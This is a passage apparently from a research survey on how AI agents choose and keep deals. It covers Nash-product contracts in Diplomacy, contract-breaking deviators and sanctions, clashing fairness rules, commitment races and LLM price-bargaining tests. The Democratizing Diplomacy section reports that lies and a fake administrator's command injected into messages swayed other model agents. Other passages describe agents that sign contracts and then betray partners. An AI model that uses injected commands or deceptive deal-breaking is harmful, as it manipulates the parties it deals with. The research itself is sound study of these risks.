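The agent does this for every possible partner.

The shortlist in step 3 uses a weighted sum instead of a product. The ratio q_G / q_I puts the two countries' values on a similar scale, so that a strong player's larger numbers don't outweigh a weak player's. If q_G is 0.14, q_I is 0.10 and β is 0.5, a gain of 0.01 for Italy counts as much as a gain of 0.007 for Germany. These gains are a tenth of Italy's no-deal value and a twentieth of Germany's. A lower β favours actions that help the proposer.

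Shortlisting actions one at a time can discard good contracts. Italy's attack on Marseilles keeps France out of Burgundy only if Germany moves to Burgundy. When the program scores the attack by itself, it draws Germany's orders from Germany's usual policy. If Germany moves to Burgundy in only one sample out of ten, the attack has this benefit only in that sample and may not make the shortlist, even though a contract would make Germany's move certain. Step 1 is also unlikely to draw an action that the policy network almost never produces, and the search won't find contracts containing actions that weren't drawn. This is a particular risk for moves that are useful only as part of an agreement, because the networks learned to play without communication.

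### An invented example

Suppose the program estimates that without a deal, Germany has a 0.14 chance of winning and Italy 0.10. The program is considering three contracts, X, Y and Z. All the numbers here are invented.

| Contract | Chances of winning (Germany, Italy) | Score if Italy's no-deal value is 0.10 | Score if it is 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.20, 0.11) | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Y | (0.17, 0.14) | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
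| Z | (0.155, 0.16) | 0.0009 | 0.00045 |

With the first no-deal values, Y has the highest score. X is best for Germany but raises Italy's chance by only 0.01.

Now suppose Italy could get 0.13 by signing a contract with Austria. X drops out because it gives Italy less than that. Y's score falls to a quarter of its earlier value and Z's to half, so Z now has the highest score. Z overtakes Y when Italy's alternative passes 0.12, so simulation errors of 0.01 or 0.02 could change which contract Germany proposes.

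### Updating the no-deal values

Step 7 simulates the whole round of negotiations inside the agent's program to handle the circularity that arises when several pairs negotiate at once.

The simulation starts from the no-deal values in step 2, which assume that nobody else makes a deal. It then assumes that each pair of players (21 pairs if all seven negotiate) would agree on the contract with the highest Nash product. Each player's no-deal value with a given partner then moves towards what it would get from its best deal with someone else. The new values change which contracts score highest, so the simulation repeats the process.

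A damping factor keeps the no-deal values from cycling endlessly by limiting how far they move in each update. Suppose Italy has a 0.10 chance of winning without a deal and could sign a contract worth 0.13 with either Austria or Turkey. Without damping, Italy's no-deal value with each country would jump to 0.13, because Italy could sign with the other one instead. Neither contract would then offer Italy any gain, so the program would predict no deals and return both values to 0.10. Both contracts would then offer a gain again, and the cycle would repeat. If the values moved only halfway each time, they would go from 0.10 to 0.115, then to 0.1225, and settle near 0.13.

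The update treats a deal with someone else as part of the no-deal point. In the theory of outside options, an alternative Italy could take at any time would only set a floor on its payoff. In the example, a floor of 0.13 rules out X but doesn't change the other scores, so the program would still choose Y. Using the alternative as the no-deal value leads to Z, which is better for Italy. But the theory of outside options is about agents who take turns making offers, and in Propose-Choose nobody can return to the talks after a refusal, so it isn't obvious which treatment predicts these negotiations better.

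### Choosing a partner

After all the proposals have been made, each agent scores the contracts that involve it, using the updated no-deal values. For each partner with whom some contract has a positive Nash product, it finds the contract with the highest product. From these, it picks the contract that gives it the best chance of winning. If no contract has a positive product, it picks the one that is best for itself among those it estimates to be better than no deal with the same partner.

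Any two players would therefore sign the contract with the highest Nash product available to them, but each player chooses its partner by how much it would get itself. Suppose Germany can sign a contract with Italy that has a Nash product of 0.0012 and gives Germany 0.17, or one with Russia that has a Nash product of 0.0008 and gives Germany 0.18. Germany chooses Russia because it gets more from that contract, even though the Nash product is lower.

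This can leave agents without a deal even when every pair could gain from one. If Germany chooses Italy, Italy chooses Austria and Austria chooses Germany, no two of them have chosen the same contract. The update in step 7 should make such mismatches rarer, because each agent has already estimated what the others could get elsewhere. But each agent runs its own simulations with its own random samples, so their estimates may differ.

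Under this protocol, an agent with a deal carries out the orders in the contract. If it has no deal, it goes back to Sampled Best Response.

### How much the negotiators gained

Kramár and colleagues had negotiating agents play against silent ones, with one to six negotiators in each game. Both types used the same policy network and chose actions by the same procedure, so they differed only in their ability to make contracts. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and divided the negotiators' average win rate by the silent agents' average win rate.

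Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, because each then had more possible partners.

These ratios make the benefit to each negotiator sound larger than it is. Suppose every game has one winner. Seven equally good players would each win about 14.3 per cent of games. If six negotiators instead each win 2.49 times as often as one silent player, the silent player wins 6.3 per cent and each negotiator wins 15.6 per cent. The silent player loses more than half its wins, which are split among the six negotiators. With a ratio of 1.56, the silent player wins 9.7 per cent and each negotiator 15.1 per cent.

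Only one player can win, so any deal that raises two players' combined chance of winning lowers the other five's by the same amount. Contract Y in the invented example raises Germany and Italy's combined chance by 0.07. If all seven players negotiated, their average chance of winning would still be one in seven. A deal with the highest Nash product is good for the two agents who sign it, but the calculation doesn't protect the other five. This doesn't matter in a board game. In other settings, a designer whose agents make deals that affect third parties would have to protect those parties separately.

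Chance is unlikely to explain the result. With 10,000 games and a win rate of about 6 per cent for the silent player, random variation would usually change the ratio of 2.49 by less than a tenth.

### Did the Nash product make the difference?

In the experiment, agents that could make binding contracts beat otherwise identical agents that couldn't. The main text of the article reports no comparison between the Nash score and another scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing contracts by their Nash product is better than choosing them some other way.

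Only the Propose-Choose agents used the Nash product, and they did better than the Mutual Proposal agents, but this doesn't show that the Nash product was the reason. Propose-Choose contracts fixed every order of both players, while the Mutual Proposal agents could agree only not to attack each other. Being able to plan a joint attack is probably worth a lot by itself. Kramár and colleagues note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than peace.

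A direct test would keep the protocol and the contracts and change only the score in step 6. Two natural alternatives to the Nash product are the sum of the gains and the proposer's own gain, provided the partner gains something too. In the invented example, with Italy's no-deal value at 0.10, the sum selects Z, the proposer's own gain selects X and the Nash product selects Y. The sum would be a serious competitor here, because chances of winning the same game provide the common scale that it needs and usually lacks.

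Kramár and colleagues justify using the Nash product by citing three of Nash's axioms: Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance to rescaling. Invariance covers only rescaling of the same measure of success, so the agents might choose different contracts if they counted the supply centres they expect to own instead of their chances of winning. Nash's uniqueness theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the agents choose from a list of sampled contracts without lotteries.

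Their more practical argument is that a proposer needs its contract to be accepted. In Propose-Choose, everyone who makes Italy an offer is competing for its single choice, so a lopsided contract is likely to lose. A proposer has to weigh its own gain against the chance that the partner will choose the contract, which rises with the partner's gain. If that chance were exactly proportional to the partner's gain, the contract with the highest Nash product would also give the proposer the highest expected gain. In practice it can't be exactly proportional, because Italy's decision also depends on its other offers, but the argument still gives a selfish proposer a reason to use the product, which the axioms alone don't.

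### What the agents leave out

A contract covers only the next turn. Italy can't agree to attack Marseilles now in return for German support next year, so it will agree to attack only if it expects enough benefit from the position at the end of this turn. Human players often trade favours over several turns, and some of the most valuable deals may be of this kind.

Contracts also involve only two players, so three neighbours who want to stop a fourth from winning can't sign a joint plan. Under Mutual Proposal they can make peace in pairs, but under Propose-Choose at least one of the three has no contract with either of the others.

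Kramár and colleagues kept the policy and value networks fixed after the original training. These networks had learned from play without negotiation, so the value network estimates the chance of winning as if no one will negotiate for the rest of the game. It will probably undervalue a position whose main strength is that neighbours will want to make deals. The researchers suggest that training negotiation and play together might produce stronger agents.

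The agents also know exactly how the game works. Given everyone's orders, they can calculate the next position without error, so they are uncertain only about what the other players will do and who will eventually win. An agent negotiating over a supply contract or a shared computing cluster would also have to predict the consequences of the deal itself. In the Propose-Choose experiment, the negotiators even knew which players could negotiate, and they ignored the others to avoid wasting their one choice.

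All the players in these games were programs that shared the same networks, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

### How other Diplomacy agents choose their plans

At about the same time as Kramár and colleagues' article, researchers at Meta published *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022). It describes Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in ordinary English. Cicero doesn't use the Nash product. Its agreements aren't binding, so it has to predict what people will do after they have talked.

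Its predictions come from an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player wants to win but also tends to play the way people do. Player i's policy πᵢ maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected value, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, τᵢ is a policy that imitates human play, and D measures how far πᵢ is from it. A large λ makes the predicted player more typical of humans, and a small one makes it more calculating. The imitation policy takes the conversation into account. If England has just agreed to withdraw a fleet, the policy gives the withdrawal a higher probability, but piKL can still predict that England will stay if staying is profitable enough.

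Cicero then chooses the action that does best against these predictions, with a slight preference for actions that fit what it has said. To decide what to propose, it considers the actions that the other player is reasonably likely to take, either because they benefit that player or because the conversation suggests them, and selects the one with the highest value for Cicero. A language model turns the two planned actions into a message, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

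Cicero needs a plan that its partner is likely enough to follow. Among such plans, it gives no further weight to how much the partner gains, whereas the Nash product counts that gain for every plan. In the invented example, if Italy were likely enough to go along with contract X, an agent choosing for Germany in this way would propose X, while the Nash rule picks Y.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know during the games that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. These scores aren't comparable with the ratio of 2.49, because the opponents and the scoring were different. They also don't show that Cicero's way of choosing proposals is better than the Nash product. Wongkamjan and colleagues later attributed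 Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

Bakhtin and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that agents trained only with each other will negotiate well with people. In earlier work on the silent game, they found that an agent trained only against itself was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly with several human players, because it hadn't learned the conventions that human allies expect. These conventions matter a lot when players can communicate only through their moves, as a game with Meta's silent agent Diplodocus illustrates. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the player Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Cicero, recalls playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres early on. He notes that players of the silent game would often take this as an act of war.

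A later paper, *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), returns to Diplomacy without communication. It fine-tunes a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, taking account of the orders already given, so the model makes a series of choices among about 26 actions instead of one choice among an astronomical number. The model is trained towards a policy that balances expected reward against human-like play, much like piKL. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM beat Cicero in games without communication, using 1.5 per cent as much training data. (They estimated Cicero's data from its use of computing hardware, because the original article doesn't give a figure.) DipLLM makes no deals, so its success doesn't directly show how to choose them.

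Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. Each model receives a written description of the board, the orders from earlier turns, its goals, its relationships with the other players, a private diary and a list of legal moves. The models exchange messages and then write their orders. The software doesn't simulate the next turn or score possible deals, so any comparison of plans happens inside the language model.

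The choice of plan then depends heavily on the instructions. One small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9 per cent of the time under the prompt that preceded a mildly aggressive one, and 24.1 per cent under the most aggressive prompt. Another, Devstral-Small, went from winning 3 of 10 games to winning 9 after the same kind of change. A designer could prompt such a model to look for balanced deals, but would have no score to check its choices against.

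Acceptance also depends less on the agents' interests. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which the other players, all copies of Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over in one round of messages. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. Lies and apologies did better, and a fake administrator's command inserted into the message shifted attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. An agent that compares its simulated chances with and without a contract would have no reason to respond to such a command. The result may not hold for stronger models, since the researchers tested only Mistral-Small as the target.

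*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives language models situations from human games and compares the negotiating tactics in their messages with those of the original players. It also fine-tunes models on human messages to make their negotiating more like a person's, which is a different aim from finding a contract that is good for both sides.

Negotiation doesn't always favour the stronger player, either. Duffy and colleagues compared two models, o3 and Kimi-K2, by having each play France against the same six opponents. In games without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher. For scale, the models they tested averaged between about 29 and 41 points in games with messages. When the players could negotiate, o3's lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made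 it reluctant to take their territory. Kramár and colleagues' agents avoid this problem in principle, because they sign a contract only when they estimate that it improves their own chance of winning, and every contract expires at the end of the turn.

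## When agents break the deal or hold different rules

The Diplomacy contracts described so far held because the researchers made them binding. The Nash rule selects a deal but gives no agent a reason to keep it. In the earlier game where each agent can help, work alone or sabotage, the Nash solution is for both to help, which gives each of them 4. But an agent whose partner helps can get 5 by working alone. If both agents agree to help and then follow their own interests, both work alone and get 3, the same as if they had made no deal. The Nash product doesn't include what an agent could get by breaking a deal.

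If a designer searches only for deals that nobody gains by breaking, the only option left in this game is working alone. The simplest remedy is to have a platform carry out the deal, so that neither agent can back out. If no platform can do this, the agents need a way to make an agent worse off for breaking a deal.

### Agents that sign contracts and break them

In a second set of experiments, Kramár and colleagues let Diplomacy agents sign a contract and then move however they liked. They compared agents that always kept their contracts with two kinds of deviator. Both kinds negotiated exactly as the honest agents did and differed from them only in how they chose their orders.

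A Simple Deviator forgets its contracts. It chooses its orders as the silent agents do, and these may or may not keep the contract.

A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partners will keep their word, and takes advantage of it.

1. It samples orders for the other players, drawing each partner's orders only from those the contract allows.
2. It finds its best action among candidates from its unrestricted policy.
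3. It finds its best action among candidates that keep all its contracts.
4. It breaks its contracts if the action from step 2 has the higher estimated chance of winning, and keeps them otherwise.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a deviating Germany knows from the contract exactly where Italy's units will go and can attack whatever they leave exposed.

Even Simple Deviators won significantly more often than honest agents, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. If a single deviator won three times as often as each of six honest opponents, it would win a third of the games and each opponent would win a ninth.

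### Punishing deviators

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse to make any more deals with an agent that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make that agent lose. For the rest of the game, a Sanctioning Agent i that has been a victim of agent j chooses the action that maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning. The researchers set α to 1, so lowering the deviator's chance by a point is worth as much as raising its own by a point.

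Suppose Germany has broken a contract with Italy, and Italy has two possible actions. The first gives Italy a 0.12 chance of winning and Germany 0.20, for a score (Italy's chance minus Germany's) of −0.08. The second gives Italy 0.11 and Germany 0.15, for a score of −0.04. Italy chooses the second because its score is higher, lowering its own chance by 0.01 and Germany's by 0.05. The other five players gain the combined 0.06 without giving up anything to punish Germany.

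Binary Negotiators either beat the Conditional Deviators or significantly reduced their advantage. Sanctioning worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Agents using either defence treat honest partners as before, so they keep the benefits of negotiating.

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break a contract for the slightest advantage, which turns other players against them early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and a measure of the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried a range of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair of values against six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows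 the results for the most successful thresholds.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

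Betrayal may not be why the agent wins more than half of these games, since it waits until its partners are weak and may already be ahead by then. The overall advantage is also very small. With a win rate of about one in seven over 40,000 games, chance alone would typically change the ratio of win rates by about 1.4 per cent, and the best of many settings tends to look better than it is.

Kramár and colleagues nevertheless describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium. A Sanctioning Agent could gain slightly by learning to deviate late in the game. If several agents did so, punishing them all would hurt an agent's own results enough that it could gain by giving up punishment. Agents that kept learning might therefore become less cooperative over time.

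Deals can be more stable in repeated games. Suppose the two agents that agreed to help each other now play the same game many times, and each responds to a broken deal by working alone from then on. An agent that breaks the deal gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping the deal is worthwhile if there is always at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. But a game of Diplomacy ends, and a player betrayed on turn 93 of 110 has little time to respond. The researchers suggest having agents play several games against the same opponents, or giving them reputations or something like a court.

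### When the rules give incompatible answers

Agents that would keep any deal may still fail to reach one if they follow different bargaining rules. In the earlier division of one unit, where A's utility is its share and B's is the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives A 0.667 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives B 0.382. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 1.049, about a twentieth more than the unit available, so they reach no agreement and both get nothing.

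The table shows the utilities of A and B for each pair of demands.

| | B demands 0.333 (Nash) | B demands 0.382 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.667 (Nash) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0, 0) |
| A demands 0.618 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | (0.618, 0.577) | (0.618, 0.618) |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to follow the same rule, whichever rule it is, but A prefers Nash and B prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. A does better by insisting on 0.667 only if it thinks the chance that B will insist on 0.382 is below about 7 per cent, and B's threshold is almost the same. Agents that weighed this risk would seldom both insist. They are more likely to do so if their owners have built the rules into them, or if the rules recommend more widely different splits.

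### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in agents trained separately by different owners. They use "normative disagreement" to mean a clash between reasonable principles for choosing among deals that benefit both sides.

One of their games is an uneven version of the concert game. If both agents choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach has the larger total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off agent. The Nash solution is a shared coin toss between the two concerts, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In a symmetric concert game, every rule that treats the agents alike would select the coin toss, so agents using different rules of this kind would still agree.

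In their other uneven game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can pick up some coins only by acting together, and always picking these up together gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A rule that also values equality lets the other player sometimes take a coin for itself. For comparison, the researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each of which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

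The researchers trained agents with two methods. In LOLA, each agent accounts for how its learning will affect the other's learning. In the other method, a version of tit-for-tat, an agent learns a plan that maximises a measure of joint welfare and a way to punish opponents who depart from that plan. The measure was either the total reward or the total reward minus a penalty for inequality. They then paired agents from separate training runs.

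In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In the uneven games, pairs with the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different measures did much worse. LOLA has no explicit welfare measure, but different runs settled on different outcomes in the uneven concert game. So two owners could use the same algorithm and still end up with agents that can't coordinate.

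The tit-for-tat agents sometimes made matters worse by treating a different idea of fairness as cheating and punishing it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave some of these agents a set of acceptable measures of fairness. If the opponent seems to be following another measure in the set, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that no measure in the set explains. The table shows the results in the uneven coin game. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two measures.

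| Measures one player accepts | Other player accepts total only | Other player accepts equality-adjusted total only | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality-adjusted total only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players held different measures, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which. The score was probably low when each player held the measure that favoured it, and high when each held the one that favoured its opponent. The division between A and B works the same way, since their demands are compatible if A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash.

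The drawback of flexibility is that an agent that accepts both measures ends up following its opponent's whenever the opponent accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose each of two rules leads to an equilibrium when both agents follow it. If the agents follow different rules, neither can get more than it would by switching to the other's rule, since otherwise the other's rule wouldn't lead to an equilibrium. An agent that does better than this against opponents with other rules must give up the equilibrium, so some opponent can exploit it.

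None of these agents used the Nash product, so the experiments don't show how often Nash agents would clash with others. The agents also knew each other's rewards, which removes one source of disagreement that real negotiators would face.

### Committing to a rule in advance

Agents may also choose to be inflexible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Similarly, an agent that commits to a favourable rule before its opponent does can leave the opponent with a choice between that rule and no deal. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or learned what the other is doing.

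Two agents can end up in conflict if each commits to a rule without knowing about the other's commitment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. He argues that software could make binding commitments more easily than people can, by altering its own code, though he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

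An agent could avoid the clash by waiting to see what its opponent has committed to. But the opponent may have anticipated this, as *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains in a discussion from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The opponent's program can be written to demand more from any agent that looks first, since such an agent is probably prepared to adjust. An agent may then prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. Delays in learning about the other side's commitment have a similar effect. The Center gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either learns what the other has done.

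An agent can resist an unfavourable rule without refusing every deal. Suppose B thinks A should get 0.618, but A demands 0.667. B can commit to accepting with a probability just below 0.927. A then expects slightly less than 0.618 from its demand, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks is fair. If A makes the demand anyway, the talks fail about 7 per cent of the time instead of always. But B has to know A's utilities to set this probability, and be willing to turn down a deal it prefers to no deal.

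### Limiting the loss without agreeing on a rule

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' strategies that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the damage of a war without having to agree on a fair division.

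DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply this idea to programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner might tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot, expecting the other assistant to give way.

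The proposed programs keep these original demands but add a second stage in case they clash.

1. Each program checks that the other also has a second stage. If it doesn't, the program acts on its original instructions.
2. The programs work out what their original instructions would lead to.
3. If the result isn't Pareto-optimal, each program lists outcomes it would accept that are at least as good for both agents. The list can depend on how the other program draws up its own.
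4. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks a point in the overlap that no other point there improves on for both agents. Otherwise, the original result stands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for both owners. The first assistant can safely add outcomes that give the second owner exactly 1 to those it accepts, because the second owner would get at least that much from any Pareto-optimal outcome. If the first assistant also accepted outcomes that gave the second owner 2, the second assistant would have a reason to reject slot 1 and hold out for them.

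The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the four-deal example, if lotteries can include the no-deal outcome, A is sure of 4 and B of 2. That is better than the 2 and 1 they get without a deal, but well below the 8 and 6 they get from Q. In the division of one unit, it guarantees nothing, because giving everything to the other agent is Pareto-optimal. A and B could still lose the whole unit by insisting on different rules. The guarantee helps most when failed talks lead to something worse than any Pareto-optimal deal, such as a war that leaves both sides worse off than giving in would.

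The guarantee also has demanding conditions. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton list three main ones in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*: agents commit independently of each other, everyone can verify the commitments, and everyone knows the payoffs. Each agent must also believe that the others won't bargain harder because it has added the second stage. The proof shows only that adding this stage does an agent no harm, so the result also assumes that indifferent agents will add it. The agents can use different bargaining rules, but they need a common format for their programs and the same selection rule for step 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the selection rule wouldn't cause another dispute, because agents could offset its effects by changing their lists.

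A later essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), drops several of these assumptions, so agents can commit at different times and in stages. Its model doesn't assume that they will coordinate on a bargaining solution such as Nash's.

### Whether agents would converge on the Nash solution

Agents might avoid all this if the Nash solution were a focal point, meaning that each chooses it because it expects the others to. This is plausible because Nash's is the best-known bargaining rule, it doesn't require a common scale of utility, and arguments from axioms, alternating offers and step-by-step concessions all lead to it. An agent that has to guess which rule a stranger follows could reasonably start with the Nash solution.

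But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is also well known and doesn't need a common scale either. An agent that would do better under that rule has a reason to commit to it, however prominent Nash's rule is. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but doesn't find the usual arguments for this convincing.

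Even two agents committed to Nash's rule may disagree about the deal if they use different no-deal points. In the game with helping and sabotage, that choice decides whether the Nash solution is (4, 4) or (2, 5). Agent 2 could insist that (2, 5) is the Nash solution with as much justification as agent 1 has for (4, 4). For the rule to be a focal point in practice, the agents would also need to agree on how to set the no-deal point and measure utility.

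Owners who can talk before they deploy their agents can write all of this into a shared standard, and the Nash solution is a natural starting point because it is well known. Owners who can't talk beforehand could have their agents propose the Nash solution first, accept other rules that treat both sides alike, and include a fallback for incompatible demands. Such an agent would sometimes get less than a stubborn opponent, but it would lose fewer deals.

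## How close language-model agents come to the Nash solution

Companies have begun to let language models negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses them for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Nobody programmed these models to maximize the product of the parties' gains, so researchers have to measure whether their deals come close to the Nash solution.

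### Ways to measure the gap

An evaluator who knows both agents' utilities can calculate the Nash deal and compare it with the deal the agents reached. One measure is the straight-line distance between the two deals on a graph of the agents' gains. Because each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, the evaluator first divides each agent's gains by the largest gain that agent could get. Another measure is the Nash product of the deal reached, as a share of the highest possible Nash product. The table gives both measures for the four-deal example, along with total gain as a share of the largest possible total, which some studies report instead.

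| Deal | Gains (A, B) | Distance from the Nash deal | Share of the best Nash product | Share of the largest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 1) | 0.76 | 40% | 100% |
| Q | (6, 5) | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| R | (2, 7) | 0.44 | 47% | 69% |
| T | (3, 4) | 0.29 | 40% | 54% |

T is the closest deal to Q, even though it is worse than Q for both agents. P and T have the same Nash product, although P strongly favors one agent and T leaves value that the agents could have shared. An evaluator can tell such deals apart by also measuring the distance to the nearest Pareto-optimal deal, which is 0 for P and 0.29 for T.

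When two agents bargain over one price and care only about money, an evaluator can use the price alone to measure how close they come to the Nash solution. If the price misses the midpoint by a fraction δ of the surplus, one side gains 0.5 + δ of the surplus and the other gains 0.5 − δ, so the deal achieves 1 − 4δ² of the best Nash product. In the earlier car sale, where the Nash price was 9,000, a price of 9,400 gives a δ of 0.2 and 84 per cent of the best product. A price of 9,990 gives 2 per cent.

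Both prices produce a deal with total gains of the full 2,000, so a high deal rate and high total gains can't show that deals are balanced. The average deviation from the Nash price can also mislead. If half the cars sell for 9,400 and half for 8,600, the average deviation is zero, even though no car sold at the Nash price.

Researchers measured negotiation methods against the Nash solution before language models could negotiate, as Zheng, Dai and colleagues did with their multi-issue method. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) credits shared tools, such as the GENIUS simulator and the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, with helping the older field of automated negotiation mature. The competition's predefined utility functions let an evaluator calculate the Nash deal exactly. But researchers in that field have also ranked agents by what each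 one gets for itself, as in the tests of MiCRO, and most studies of language models have done something similar.

### Bargaining over the price of groceries

*Used Car Salesbots?* measures how far five models deviate from the Nash price: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In each trial, two copies of one model played the buyer and the seller of an everyday item such as rice, soap or tinned tuna. The researchers drew the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay from separate ranges, with the seller's range below the buyer's, so a deal was always worthwhile. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00.

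The agents had up to six rounds. In each round, both simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two. If they never agreed, neither gained anything.

There were four conditions. Both agents knew both limits in the first, only the seller knew both in the second, only the buyer knew both in the third, and each agent knew only its own in the fourth. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played eight trials of each of ten items in every condition, or 320 trials in total.

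Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the trials in each condition ended in a deal. The table shows the average deviation from the Nash price as a fraction of the surplus. A positive number means that the average price favoured the seller.

| Model | Both informed | Buyer uninformed | Seller uninformed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.019 | −0.210 | +0.182 | −0.027 |
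| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.064 | −0.212 | +0.145 | −0.030 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.039 | −0.169 | +0.126 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.001 | −0.092 | +0.166 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.068 | −0.083 | +0.151 | +0.096 |

When both agents knew both limits, the average price differed from the Nash price by no more than 7 per cent of the surplus. If every price had differed by exactly 7 per cent, each sale would have achieved 98 per cent of the maximum Nash product. The true figure must be lower, because individual prices vary around the average and the Nash product falls faster as a price moves further from the Nash price.

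When only one side was informed, the uninformed side did better than the informed side with all five models. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so the Nash price is $2.10. A deviation of −0.21 means a price of about $1.91, so an uninformed buyer gains 64 cents and the informed seller gains 26. Calculating the Nash price from the agents' beliefs instead of the true limits changes these deviations only slightly.

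Economic theory predicts the opposite, that an informed bargainer can take most of the surplus. That prediction comes from models in which one side can make a final offer or signal its position by delaying, not from this six-round game. Still, an agent that knows more should be able to do at least as well.

The researchers' explanation is that the informed agent concedes towards an extreme opening price from the uninformed one. In a trial where neither side was informed, for example, a buyer opened at $1.50 for a loaf of bread and noted privately that it meant to anchor the talks near the seller's likely limit. An agent that knows both limits can work out the midpoint and may open closer to it, which would put it at a disadvantage when the two sides move towards each other. The study doesn't test this directly.

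### Dishonest messages and training for profit

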